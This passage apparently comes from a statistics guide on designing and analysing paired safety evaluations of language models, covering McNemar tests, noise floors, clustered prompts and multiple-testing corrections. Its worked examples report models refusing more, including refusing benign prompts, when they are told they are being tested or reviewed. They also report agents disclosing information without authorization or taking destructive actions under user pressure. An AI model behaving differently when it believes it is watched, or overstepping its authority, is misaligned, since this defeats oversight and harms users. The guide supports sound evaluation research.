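An evaluator can measure this background noise by running the prompts through condition A twice and counting the verdicts that change. The count includes variation in both the model's answers and the grader's labels. If 1.5% of verdicts change between two runs of A, and 2% change between A and B, most of the changes between A and B probably reflect noise.

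The two runs also provide a check on the procedure, because their discordant pairs should split about evenly. If McNemar's test finds a difference between two runs of the same condition, something probably changed between them. One possible cause is that providers may replace a model without changing its name, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out. Sending the requests for both conditions in random order over the same period keeps such a change from affecting one condition more than the other.

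Background rates vary too much between models for an evaluator to use one model's rate for another. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), a study of systems that choose which model should handle each request, ran all its models and tasks twice. The number of results that changed between runs ranged from none for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 32 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the overall rate was 5.37%.

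That study used the rate, 5.37%, as a noise floor and judged its best policy's lead of 17 out of 294 items (5.78%) to be just above it. This comparison is too strict because changes between runs go in both directions and mostly cancel. The rate amounts to about 16 changed items, and if each change were equally likely to go either way, a net change of ten or more would occur only about 2% of the time. The background rate is useful for calculating how many prompts an evaluation needs, but a net difference can be real without exceeding it.

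### More answers or more prompts

Averaging several answers to each prompt reduces the noise. Miller gives the number of prompts needed when condition A answers each prompt K_A times and condition B answers it K_B times:

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ².

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the average variances of repeated answers to the same prompt. The term ω² is the variance across prompts of the true difference between the conditions, which is the difference after averaging infinitely many answers to each prompt. More answers per prompt shrink the terms containing σ_A² and σ_B² but leave ω² unchanged.

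Miller's example has 198 questions, with ω² = 1/9 and σ_A² = σ_B² = 1/6. Increasing the number of answers per question from one to ten reduces the MDE from 13.2 to 7.5 points, and unlimited answers would reduce it only to about 6.6 points. Asking about 610 questions once each would also give an MDE of 7.5 points, with less than a third as many responses as asking 198 questions ten times each.

For yes-or-no verdicts, running A twice and B twice on the same prompts gives estimates of σ_A² and σ_B². Two runs of A disagree on an average share 2σ_A² of the prompts, so σ_A² is half of A's background rate, and the same holds for B. With one answer per prompt from each of A and B, the total variance is ψ − δ², and subtracting σ_A² and σ_B² leaves ω².

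In the running example, ψ = 2% and δ = 1 point. If 1.2% of verdicts change when either condition is repeated, then σ_A² = σ_B² = 0.6% and ω² = 0.79%.

| Answers per prompt under each condition | Prompts needed | Total responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,560 | 3,120 |
| 2 | 1,090 | 4,360 |
| 4 | 860 | 6,850 |
| 10 | 710 | 14,300 |
| Unlimited | 620 | unlimited |

If the evaluator has plenty of prompts, one answer to each is the cheapest plan. Repeated answers are worthwhile when prompts are scarce or expensive to write. Miller's rule is to stop adding answers once the remaining answer noise is small compared with the variance between prompts. Taking costs into account, the cheapest number of answers is about

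K = √[(σ_A² + σ_B²)/ω² × (cost of a new prompt / cost of one more answer from each condition)],

or one if the result is below one. In the example, if an expert-written prompt costs 20 times as much as a pair of graded answers, the best choice is five or six answers per prompt.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared these sources of noise across many pairs of models and benchmarks. At temperatures of 0.7 to 1, variation between answers was usually larger than variation between questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, averaging several answers to each question reduced the smallest significant difference in a paired comparison from about 8 points to between 2 and 4. Wang only measured whether answers were correct, so the results don't show whether the same holds for refusals, where most prompts get the same verdict every time.

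Miller states that the formula assumes a paired analysis, and its ω² subtracts the covariance between the two models' scores. With one yes-or-no answer per prompt, its variance is ψ − δ², the same as in Kotawala's paired formula. Kotawala describes Miller's formula as unpaired and reports that his own needs less than half as many questions, but that saving is over the separate-groups calculation, not Miller's formula.

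When each prompt has several answers, its score becomes a fraction and McNemar's test no longer applies directly. The evaluator instead averages the scores for each prompt under each condition, takes the difference between the conditions, and divides the mean difference by its standard error across prompts. Miller warns against pooling all the answers as if each came from a separate prompt.

Taking the majority verdict for each prompt would allow McNemar's test, but it wouldn't measure the rate of unsafe responses, because a prompt that produces one five times in 25 would count as safe. Larsen recommends at least three answers per prompt because a single answer often differs from the majority. For Llama, agreement fell from 98.7% at temperature zero to 90.3% at 1.0. This disagreement matters when deciding whether a particular prompt is safe, but single answers over many prompts still give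 an unbiased estimate of how often the model responds unsafely.

Averaging over several answers to each prompt is a better way to reduce noise than lowering the temperature. Miller shows that a lower temperature can turn variation between answers to the same prompt into variation between prompts, which this averaging can't reduce. In his true-or-false example, the variance across questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. Lowering the temperature can also change the average score, so the evaluation should use the temperature at which people will use the model.

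### Prompts that come from the same source

An evaluator who writes 100 harmful requests and paraphrases each one ten times has 1,000 prompts but less evidence than 1,000 separate requests would give. If an updated model begins to answer one request, it will probably answer several of its paraphrases too. Translations and filled-in templates cause the same problem.

The design effect is the factor by which the required sample grows:

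design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC.

Here m is the average number of prompts in a group, and the intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how closely prompts in the same group resemble each other. For a paired evaluation, the relevant ICC is that of the change in verdict, which is +1, −1 or 0 for each prompt. If the ICC is 0.1, groups of ten have a design effect of 1.9, and the running example needs about 2,980 prompts instead of 1,570. If the verdicts on all paraphrases of a request change together, the design effect is ten and the evaluator needs 1,570 separate requests.

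Miller found that allowing for related prompts greatly increased the standard errors of single models' scores. MGSM has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, and allowing for the translations made its standard error 1.88 times as large, a design effect of about 3.5. For DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error was 3.05 times as large, a design effect of about 9.3. The effect on a paired comparison may be smaller, because pairing cancels the passage difficulty that both models share.

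Kotawala measured the effect on paired comparisons, using the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro as groups. The median ICC was only 0.001, but with an average of 859 questions per subject, the design effect was still 1.88. Accounting for this raised the number of unresolved gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten from four to six of the nine.

The largest change was for the models ranked fourth and fifth, which were 6.61 points apart. The number of questions needed to compare them rose from 432 to 13,621, more than the benchmark's 12,032, because the gap came mainly from particular subjects. The higher figure assumes that the extra questions come from new subjects. With an ICC of 0.036, even unlimited questions on the same 14 subjects would give only as much information as about 390 independent questions.

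Kotawala presents this as a sensitivity analysis because 14 groups are too few for precise estimates. When he resampled the subjects, at least five gaps remained unresolved in 99.9% of the samples. Splitting each subject in half left five unresolved, and grouping questions by difficulty left all nine unresolved. The difficulty result deserves less weight because he defined those groups using the scores of the models he was comparing.

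Whether the correction is appropriate depends on the conclusion the evaluator wants to draw. An evaluator who cares only about those 14 subjects doesn't need to treat them as a sample of all possible subjects, and the same applies to a developer's fixed list of harm categories. But templates and the original requests behind a set of paraphrases should be treated as samples, because they represent the many others that users might write.

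*Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma*, a study that compared patients' answers with their relatives', describes a version of McNemar's test for grouped pairs, developed by Durkalski and colleagues. When all groups are the same size, it reduces to

χ² = (b − c)² / Σ(b_k − c_k)²,

where b_k and c_k are the numbers of changes in each direction within group k. Suppose the 15-to-5 split comes from 100 requests with ten paraphrases each. If the 20 changes fall in 20 different requests, χ² = 100/20 = 5 and p = 0.025, as in the ordinary chi-squared version. If three requests account for five changes each towards compliance, and one request accounts for all five in the other direction, χ² = 100/100 = 1 and p = 0.32. The evidence then amounts to three requests against one.

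Like the ordinary chi-squared test, this version relies on an approximation that is poor when only a few groups contain any changes. It is then safer to count each request once, according to the direction of its net change, and apply the exact or mid-p test to those counts. An evaluator who can run 1,000 prompts will usually learn more from 1,000 separate requests than from ten versions each of 100 requests.

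## Why separate tests in each cell rarely reject

A factorial evaluation runs every combination of several factors. Four models in six languages, for example, make 24 cells. Evaluators commonly run McNemar's test in each cell and then correct for having run 24 tests. Each test uses only a small part of the data and must meet a stricter significance threshold, which compound to reduce its power.

In the running example, a single test at the 5% level needs about 1,570 prompts to detect a one-point difference with 80% power. To detect the same difference in each of 24 cells after correcting for multiple tests, an evaluator needs about 3,070 prompts per cell, or 73,700 pairs of responses in total, which is 47 times as many. Testing each cell separately accounts for a factor of 24, and the correction for a factor of about two.

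### How little evidence each cell holds

Suppose the evaluator can run only 1,570 pairs and spreads them evenly over the 24 cells. Each cell then gets about 65 prompts. At a discordance rate of 2%, those prompts produce one or two discordant pairs, too few for even an uncorrected test to reject the null hypothesis.

Many evaluators instead run the whole prompt set in every cell. Each added cell then requires another full run, so the prompt set is often small. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* compared human and AI judges in 48 cells, with at most eight clips in each. Even an 8-to-0 split has p = 0.0078, which becomes 0.375 when multiplied by 48 to correct for the number of tests. The paper appropriately treats its individual significant cells only as hypotheses to confirm.

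### What the corrections control

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false rejection in a family of tests. If an evaluator ran 24 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false rejection, that probability would be 71%.

Tests that share data are usually less likely to produce at least one false alarm than the same number of independent tests. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) simulated four equally good models answering the same questions and compared every pair. The six uncorrected tests produced at least one false alarm in 19.2% of simulations, compared with 26.5% for independent tests. With a Bonferroni correction, the rate was 4.2%.

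The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of tests, m, and holds every p-value to that threshold. The Holm correction also keeps the family-wise error rate at or below α, but it rejects at least as often. As *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) sets out, the evaluator puts the p-values in ascending order and keeps rejecting for as long as

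p₍ₖ₎ ≤ α / (m − k + 1),

where p₍ₖ₎ is the kth smallest. The smallest p-value has to meet α/m, the next α/(m − 1), and so on. At the first failure the evaluator stops, and that test and all the remaining ones count as non-significant.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, which *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) defines as the expected share of false discoveries among the rejections. This is a weaker guarantee than family-wise control. The evaluator finds the largest k for which p₍ₖ₎ ≤ kα/m, where p₍ₖ₎ is the k-th smallest of the m p-values, and rejects the k hypotheses with the smallest p-values.

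*Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026) ran McNemar's test on four pairs of models that had classified the same 546 symptom descriptions. These four tests form a family small enough to work through by hand. The table gives the published raw and Holm-adjusted p-values, and the other two columns are calculated from the raw ones. An adjusted p-value already includes the correction, so a reader can compare it directly with 0.05.

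| Discordant pairs | Raw p | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 22 | 0.0010 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 17 to 6 | 0.0347 | 0.139 | 0.104 | 0.069 |
| 28 to 39 | 0.2218 | 0.887 | 0.444 | 0.296 |
| 31 to 38 | 0.4701 | 1.000 | 0.470 | 0.470 |

The second comparison, between Gemini and Grok, is significant before correction but not after any of the three corrections. Bonferroni multiplies its p-value by four, Holm by three and Benjamini–Hochberg by two.

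### How many changed verdicts a corrected test needs

If all d changed verdicts go in the same direction, p = 2^(1−d), so a stricter threshold requires more than six of them. The table uses the threshold α/m, which at least one cell must meet before Holm's method can reject any hypothesis. The last two columns show what is needed for 80% power under the normal approximation, and the exact test requires slightly more.

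| Tests in the family (m) | Threshold (0.05/m) | Fewest changes, all one way, that can reject | Discordant pairs needed at a 75:25 split | Prompts per cell for a one-point difference at ψ = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 6 | 29 | 1,570 |
| 6 | 0.0083 | 8 | 46 | 2,420 |
| 24 | 0.0021 | 10 | 58 | 3,070 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 12 | 71 | 3,730 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 16 | 92 | 4,790 |

The number of discordant pairs needed rises fastest over the first few tests. It doubles from 29 to 58 between one test and 24, but rises by only 34 more between 24 and 1,000. Each doubling of the number of tests raises the minimum by about one changed verdict.

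Removing comparisons from a large family therefore helps little. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) applies the Holm correction to all 40 of its paired comparisons, and separately to the 28 that the researchers had fixed in writing before collecting the main data. The smaller family is easier to defend because the researchers couldn't have chosen it to suit the results. But the minimum is 11 changed verdicts in both cases, and the number required at a 75:25 split falls only from 63 to 60.

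Any test with a limited number of possible outcomes has a minimum of this kind. *Nonparametric relevance-shifted multiple testing procedures for the analysis of high-dimensional multivariate data* reports a simulation that compared two groups on 50 variables. With six subjects per group, the smallest Holm-adjusted p-value that any data could produce was 0.108, so the analysis could not detect any effect, however large. *Significant Subgraph Mining with Multiple Testing Correction* (2014) credits Tarone with observing that tests that can never reach the threshold can't cause false alarms. Corrections for discrete data, which the next section covers, therefore leave such tests out when counting how many tests to correct for.

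Two other studies show how a correction reduces power when the sample is fixed. Kotawala calculated that a Bonferroni correction for his 40 leaderboard comparisons multiplies the required number of questions by 2.11, and that Holm can't require more. With correction, the number of unresolved gaps rose from 11 to 14. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compared 37 models on survey responses, which makes 666 pairs. With 100 observations per comparison, the correction raised the MDE from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations.

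A correction alone is therefore affordable for an evaluator with plenty of discordant pairs. The trouble comes when the cells already have too few.

### A study with 24 increases and four significant ones

*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models refuse more often when they have reason to think they are being tested. It used four open models (Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-32B, Qwen2.5-72B and Sarvam-M) and six languages (English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada). In each language, every model answered the same 199 harmful and 200 benign prompts once with each of five short notes placed before the prompt, which produced 47,880 responses. A language model labelled each response without seeing the note, the language or the name of the model that wrote it.

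The secondary comparison used two notes that both mention logging. One gives the purpose as service quality and product improvement, and the other mentions a review by an AI safety team for compliance with usage policies. Neither contains the word "test" or "evaluation", so the comparison separates the effect of a safety review from that of monitoring alone.

With the safety-review note, refusal of harmful requests rose in all 24 cells, by an average of 4.6 percentage points (95% interval 3.6 to 5.7). Garg and colleagues also ran McNemar's test in each cell. The rise was significant in eleven cells before the Holm correction and in four after it.

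The published counts show why the average result and the results in individual cells differ. The verdict changed in 406 of the 4,776 pairs of responses, a discordance rate of 8.5%. Of those changes, 313 (77%) were towards refusal and 93 were away from it. But each cell had only 199 pairs, of which an average of about 17 were discordant.

With 17 discordant pairs, the exact test at the 5% level rejects when the split is 13 to 4 or more uneven. If the true split is 77 to 23, that happens about 65% of the time. At α = 0.05/24, a 15-to-2 split just misses the threshold (p = 0.0023), so rejection requires a split of at least 16 to 1, and power falls to about 7%.

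The second figure is sensitive to the exact number of pairs because only whole-number splits are possible. With 18 pairs, a 16-to-2 split is enough to reject, and the power is 18%. In either case, the test would usually miss the effect.

The same calculation can use the actual number of discordant pairs in each cell, which ranged from 6 to 32. If the true split were 77 to 23 in every cell, we would expect about 12 rejections without a correction and about four at the corrected threshold. The study found 11 and four. This mix of significant and non-significant cells is about what a single shared split would produce, so it gives no reason to think that the safety-review note works in four cells and fails in the other twenty.

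None of the four significant cells is in English, but across the four English cells 35 verdicts changed towards refusal and 11 away from it (76% to 24%). Gemma-3-27B had no significant cell even before the correction, and its split was 41 to 16 (72% to 28%). English and Gemma had fewer discordant pairs per cell than average, so their tests had less power. A reader who looked only at the significance column might conclude that the note affects only Indic languages.

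The average effect of 4.6 points was smaller than the MDE. With 199 prompts and a discordance rate of 8.5%, the MDE was about 5.8 points for an uncorrected test and 8.1 points for the strictest Holm threshold. To detect the average effect with 80% power at that threshold, Garg and colleagues would have needed about 610 prompts per cell, three times as many as they had. They would have needed about 310 even without a correction.

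Changing the test or the correction would have helped only partly. Under Holm, the fifth smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/20 = 0.0025, but it was 0.0043. The mid-p version of the test lowers it to 0.0026, which is still slightly too high, so only four cells would have been significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would have given eight, but with the weaker guarantee.

A cell can survive the correction and still be unreliable for other reasons. Two of the four significant cells are in Telugu, the language in which a native speaker most often disagreed with the automated grader. In every Telugu disagreement, the grader had labelled the response a refusal, while the speaker considered it compliant. Two of the four cells are also from Qwen2.5-72B, and about a fifth of its responses to harmful prompts in those languages were cut off at the length limit. Either problem may affect both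 notes equally and largely cancel out, but a small p-value doesn't show that this happened.

These cells also had more discordant pairs than many safety evaluations would. With the monitoring note alone, the models refused between 58% and 93% of the harmful requests, which left plenty of room for verdicts to change. At a discordance rate of 2%, the 199 prompts in a cell would produce only about four discordant pairs.

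#### Nine changes, all in the same direction

Garg and colleagues also compared a plain note with one stating that the conversation was a formal, scored safety evaluation. On benign prompts, this comparison measures whether mentioning a test causes needless refusals. In Bengali, Gemma refused 7 of 200 prompts with the plain note and 16 with the evaluation note. Nine verdicts changed, all towards refusal, yet the Holm-adjusted p-value was 0.082.

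The raw p-value for nine changes in one direction is 0.0039. Three other benign cells had smaller p-values, so the Holm correction multiplied this one by 21. One more change towards refusal would have brought the adjusted value down to 0.041. The published 95% interval for the cell runs from 2.0 to 7.5 points and excludes zero because the intervals aren't adjusted for multiple tests. They also come from a bootstrap, which is unreliable when so few verdicts change.

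Under Holm, a cell's result depends on the other cells. On the harmful prompts, Gemma had a 10-to-0 split in Kannada. Of the 24 cells, 21 had smaller p-values, so Holm multiplied the p-value for this cell by only three, to 0.006. A 9-to-0 split would also have been significant, with an adjusted p-value of 0.012. The same 9-to-0 split could be non-significant if the effects in the other cells were weaker, because Holm would then multiply its p-value by more.

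Seven of the 24 benign cells had fewer than ten discordant pairs. These included all four English cells, which had one, six, five and three. In three of the English cells, no split of the discordant pairs could have been significant, even without a correction. Garg and colleagues note that benign refusals are rare in English and describe the effect there as "not detected", which is more accurate than saying there was none.

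#### Which cells deserve a conclusion

Some researchers decide in advance which tests to interpret. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026) excludes comparisons with fewer than 20 discordant pairs as underpowered. The count includes discordant pairs in both directions, so the rule doesn't favour either condition. It would keep nine of the 24 cells in the safety-review comparison of Garg and colleagues.

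Twenty pairs are still too few for most purposes. If the true split is three to one, the exact test with 20 pairs has about 62% power at a threshold of 0.05 and 9% at 0.05/24. No fixed minimum is right for every family of tests, because the number of pairs required depends on the split and the number of tests.

*How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* uses a better rule. The researchers calculate each test's power to detect a chosen effect at the Holm threshold, and draw a conclusion from the test only if that power is at least 80%. An evaluator who applies this rule to McNemar's test should fix the effect beforehand, as the smallest difference that would matter, and use the observed discordance rate only to calculate power. The evaluator can still report counts and intervals for cells with less than 80% power.

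### When separate tests do reject

A factorial design with a test in every cell can still work well if there are enough discordant pairs or the split between them is sufficiently one-sided. Garg and colleagues' main comparison, between the plain note and the explicit one, was significant on harmful prompts in 23 of 24 cells. It used the same models, languages, prompts and correction as the safety-review comparison.

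| Comparison | Discordant pairs per cell | Overall split | Average rise in refusals | Cells significant before Holm | After Holm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit test note against plain note, harmful prompts | 31 | 95:5 | 13.8 points | 23 | 23 |
| Safety review against service-quality logging, harmful prompts | 17 | 77:23 | 4.6 points | 11 | 4 |
| Explicit test note against plain note, benign prompts | 15 | 77:23 | 3.9 points | 10 | 3 |

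The explicit note produced nearly twice as many discordant pairs on harmful prompts as the safety-review note, but how the pairs split between the two directions affected power more. With a threshold of 0.05/24, a test needs about 15 discordant pairs for 80% power if they split 95 to 5, which is half the average cell's count, and about 50 if they split 77 to 23.

Gemma in Telugu was the only cell that failed, with nine changes towards refusal and four away from it. Gemma already refused 91.5% of harmful requests there under the plain note, which left few prompts where the explicit note could increase refusals.

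Other studies with large effects have also kept almost all their significant results after correction for multiple tests. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) measured how often models refused a request with and without an opening that claimed legal authority. It applied the Holm correction to families of 20 and 12 exact McNemar tests. For Llama, Apertus and Gemma, refusals rose significantly in all three languages with both versions of the opening.

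*Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of agents' tool use, compared three conditions on six models. Sixteen of its 18 comparisons remained significant after a Bonferroni correction. The effects ranged from 21 to 57 points, well above the study's estimated minimum detectable effect of 10 to 13 points. However, those tests treated three runs of each scenario as independent, which overstates the evidence. When the researchers kept one randomly chosen run per scenario and repeated the selection 100 times, 13 of the 16 comparisons remained significant every time. The other three had the smallest effects.

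The largest set of results comes from *Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026). Luo and colleagues gave agents built on six models 210 workplace tasks under 16 sets of conditions, which varied the simulated user's behaviour, the messages from other agents and the contents of the agent's memory. Automated graders recorded whether the agent disclosed information without authorization, carried out a destructive operation or did deficient work. Of 45 exact McNemar tests in three families, 44 remained significant after Holm correction within each family.

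Nine of these tests compared a protective version of one influence with a harmful version. For example, replacing a supportive user with one who pressed for immediate progress raised the rate of unauthorized disclosure from 4.3% to 51.1%. The nine effects ranged from 21.4 to 47.5 percentage points. Even the smallest was a net change of about 220 verdicts out of 1,028, so it had at least that many discordant pairs, compared with 17 in a typical cell of the safety-review comparison by Garg and colleagues.

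Part of this strength comes from pooling, since Luo and colleagues combined all six models in each test instead of testing each model separately. Most comparisons therefore had between about 440 and 1,100 pairs, which allowed much smaller effects to remain significant after adjustment. For example, adding protective messages from other agents to a situation with a harmful user reduced disclosures by 6.3 points (adjusted p = 0.002). The width of the published interval implies about 340 discordant pairs.

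A drawback of combining models is that McNemar's test treats the six models' results on the same task as independent when they are related. For two of the three outcomes, Luo and colleagues also ran an analysis that counted each task once. All eight comparisons in that analysis, each between a group of conditions and the neutral baseline, were significant after Holm correction.

The only one of the 45 tests that didn't reject measured how the same protective messages affected deficient work. The rate rose by 1.8 points across 453 pairs, with a 95% interval from −3.4 to 6.9. That interval implies an MDE of about 7.4 points even at the uncorrected 5% level, so the test could easily have missed a reduction of the size found for disclosures.

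## Analysing a factorial evaluation so that it can answer its main question

A developer who tries a new system prompt on four models in six languages usually wants to know whether the prompt makes the models safer overall. A single test on the combined results answers that question using every changed verdict, whereas each of 24 separate tests would cover only one model in one language. The evaluator can still report an estimate with an interval for each combination of model and language.

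### Choosing the main comparison in advance

The primary contrast is the comparison that answers the evaluation's main question, and the evaluator should define it before seeing any results. In a factorial evaluation with C cells, it is usually a weighted average of the differences in the cells,

δ̄ = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + w_Cδ_C,

with weights that add up to one. Equal weights give every cell the same importance, while weights that follow traffic describe the average request from users. The choice can change the answer a great deal. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right on about 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. Its overall score is about 78% if every question counts equally and about 66% if the two subjects do.

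*Qistas*, a protocol for detecting unfair treatment, registers four hypotheses and will test each one on results from all subject domains combined. Each domain has only 30 to 40 pairs, so the protocol will report estimates and intervals for individual domains but no tests. Its software labels any slice with fewer than 25 pairs "insufficient sample". No models have been run yet.

For a safety evaluation, the 80%-power rule described earlier is a better guide, because 25 pairs may contain no changed verdicts at all.

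An evaluator who pools the domains but examines many systems still has many tests to correct for. *Qistas* will compare refusals for 10 to 12 systems on several social axes, such as region and gender, and apply one Holm correction to all the tests. Even with a single axis and 12 systems, the smallest p-value would have to be below 0.0042 to be significant. With 15 discordant pairs, the split needed for 80% power would then rise from the protocol's 84:16 to about 95:5. *Qistas* also requires a significant result in two complete runs, which guards against chance findings but lowers power further. Keeping the primary contrasts to one or a few avoids most of this loss.

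### Combining cells that share the same prompts

The simplest way to pool is to add up b and c across cells and run McNemar's test on the totals. This works if each cell has its own prompts. But most factorial evaluations reuse the same prompts in every cell, and a prompt whose verdict changes in one model is more likely to change in another. Adding up the counts treats these related changes as independent, so the p-value is too small.

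Suppose four models answer the same 250 prompts with and without a new system prompt. The 1,000 pairs of answers contain 20 changes, 15 towards compliance and five towards refusal. McNemar's test on the totals gives p = 0.041, but it assumes the pairs are independent, and the 20 changes might come from only six prompts.

| Prompts | Net change in each, across the four models |
|---|---|
| 3 | 4 towards compliance |
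| 1 | 3 towards compliance |
| 1 | 4 towards refusal |
| 1 | 1 towards refusal |

A sign-flip test gives each prompt one score, its net change across all the cells. If the system prompt has no effect, each score was equally likely to have the opposite sign. The evaluator therefore flips the signs of the scores in different combinations and counts how often the total is at least as far from zero as the observed total of 10. Six prompts allow 64 combinations of signs, and 24 of them give a total of 10 or more in either direction, so p = 24/64 = 0.375. With more prompts, a computer can draw several thousand combinations at random.

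The loss of information follows the same design effect as for paraphrases, 1 + (C − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between one prompt's changes in different cells. The table applies this formula to 200 prompts in 24 cells with ψ = 2%.

| Correlation between cells (ρ) | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent pairs | MDE for the pooled difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4,800 | 0.6 points |
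| 0.1 | 3.3 | 1,450 | 1.0 points |
| 0.3 | 7.9 | 610 | 1.6 points |
| 1 | 24 | 200 | none |

Pooling still helps greatly unless the cells are near copies of one another. A single cell with 200 prompts couldn't detect even the largest difference possible at this discordance rate, whereas the pooled test can detect a one-point difference if ρ is 0.1. But n prompts never give more information than n/ρ independent pairs (2,000 in this example), however many models the evaluator adds, so beyond a certain point only new prompts help.

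A bootstrap should keep each prompt's results together in the same way. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), a study of the software that runs AI agents, resamples whole tasks for its main comparison and keeps every model's matched results on each task. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) warns that resampling single runs greatly understates the uncertainty, and proposes resampling scenarios first, then the configurations within them, then the runs. When only a few prompts change, the sign-flip test is safer because the bootstrap has the weakness described earlier for small d.

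These methods treat the prompts as a sample but the models as fixed. The result therefore describes the four models in the evaluation, which are too few to support a claim about models in general.

#### Regression models for the same comparison

Regression can make the same pooled comparison when some cells have missing results or different numbers of prompts. An ordinary logistic regression can model the verdict as a function of condition, model and language, with standard errors that allow for correlation between results from the same prompt. Generalized estimating equations (GEE) add a working assumption about how strongly those results correlate. The estimate is more precise if the assumption is good, and with many prompts the standard errors are valid even if it is wrong. A generalized linear mixed model instead gives each prompt its own baseline tendency to produce an unsafe response,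 drawn from a common distribution.

GEE and mixed models can give very different odds ratios for the same data. In the running example, unsafe responses rose from 15 to 25 per thousand, which GEE would give as an odds ratio of about 1.7. A mixed model estimates how much the odds change for a given prompt, and its estimate is close to b/c = 15/5 = 3. Both are valid, but readers comparing studies should check which one each study reports. Reporting the difference in percentage points avoids the confusion.

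Mixed models have two further problems in safety evaluations. In a mixed model that gives each prompt its own baseline but not its own effect, the new condition shifts the log-odds equally for every prompt. If a new system prompt mainly affects weapons questions, the interval for the average effect will be too narrow. The mixed model may also be hard to fit when most prompts receive the same verdict in every cell. Luettgau and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a test of AI agents, where most tasks either always succeeded or always failed, and used a beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate.

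Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) argue for mixed models in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, two AI models may differ significantly on a benchmark's own questions but not on the wider population of similar questions. In data from 22 language models, mixed models gave narrower intervals for the wider population than simple averages did, but they required extra assumptions. They also estimated each question's difficulty, which can expose faulty questions.

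For the primary contrast, an evaluator with hundreds of prompts can use the sign-flip test or clustered standard errors and avoid those assumptions. Mixed models are more useful for studying how the effect varies.

### Pulling noisy cells towards the average

Readers will still want to know what happened in each cell. An estimate from a few changed verdicts is noisy, and the most extreme of 24 noisy estimates probably exaggerates the true effect. A hierarchical model assumes that the true effects in the cells come from one distribution, and it uses all the cells to estimate that distribution's mean and spread. It then moves each cell towards the mean:

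adjusted estimate = mean + [τ² / (τ² + s²)] × (cell's own estimate − mean).

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across cells, and s is the standard error of the cell's own estimate. An estimate with a larger s moves further.

Suppose one cell has 200 prompts and ten changes, nine in one direction and one in the other. The estimate from that cell alone is 4 points, with a 95% interval from about 0.9 to 7.1. If the mean effect is 1 point and τ is also 1 point, the adjusted estimate is 1.9 points, with an interval from about 0.2 to 3.5. If τ is instead 3 points, so that true effects differ a lot between cells, the adjusted estimate is 3.4 points.

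The result therefore depends heavily on τ, which is hard to estimate from a handful of cells. In a Bayesian version, the evaluator also supplies a prior, a distribution that describes which values were plausible before the data arrived. Luettgau and colleagues used a prior for the spread between subjects that favours values of about 0.1 or less on the log-odds scale. They had thousands of questions, so the data easily outweighed it. But for a model that refuses 98% of prompts, a difference of 0.1 in log-odds is only about 0.2 percentage points. An evaluator who used this prior in a small safety evaluation would be assuming from the start that the cells barely differ.

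Luettgau and colleagues defend priors against the usual complaint that they are subjective by arguing that an explicit assumption can at least be criticised, and they recommend simulating data from the prior to check whether it makes sense. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) agrees that hierarchical models can represent correlations between tasks that a simple bootstrap misses. But it notes that prior knowledge about performance can be hard to express as a distribution, and that these models can be harder to fit.

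The worked comparison of two language models in *HiBayES* has no term for the individual question, so it treats the two models' answers to the same question as unrelated. Before applying it to paired safety data, an evaluator should either add a term for each prompt or directly model the verdicts that differ between the two models. Examining the interval for the difference is also better than checking whether two separate intervals overlap, because they can overlap even when the difference is clear.

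*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared hierarchical Bayesian models with three simpler methods. On a benchmark for agents, the hierarchical models' estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a bootstrap of whole clusters. This stability is useful when each run is expensive, but a strong prior makes estimates stable even when the prior is wrong. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* also favours estimates and intervals, but its package uses conventional methods and a Bayesian version is left for future work.

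### What an average can hide

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that averaging can hide how a model performs in particular domains. A large safety experiment shows how serious this problem can be.

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models with a direct request and with three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first answer. Map-reduce splits a task into parts, sends them to separate workers and combines their answers. The four sets of questions covered social bias (BBQ), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), sycophancy (agreeing with whatever opinion the user expresses) and knowing which requests to refuse. Gringras ran every case under every condition, producing 62,808 responses, and analysed the 60,112 that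 remained after exclusions.

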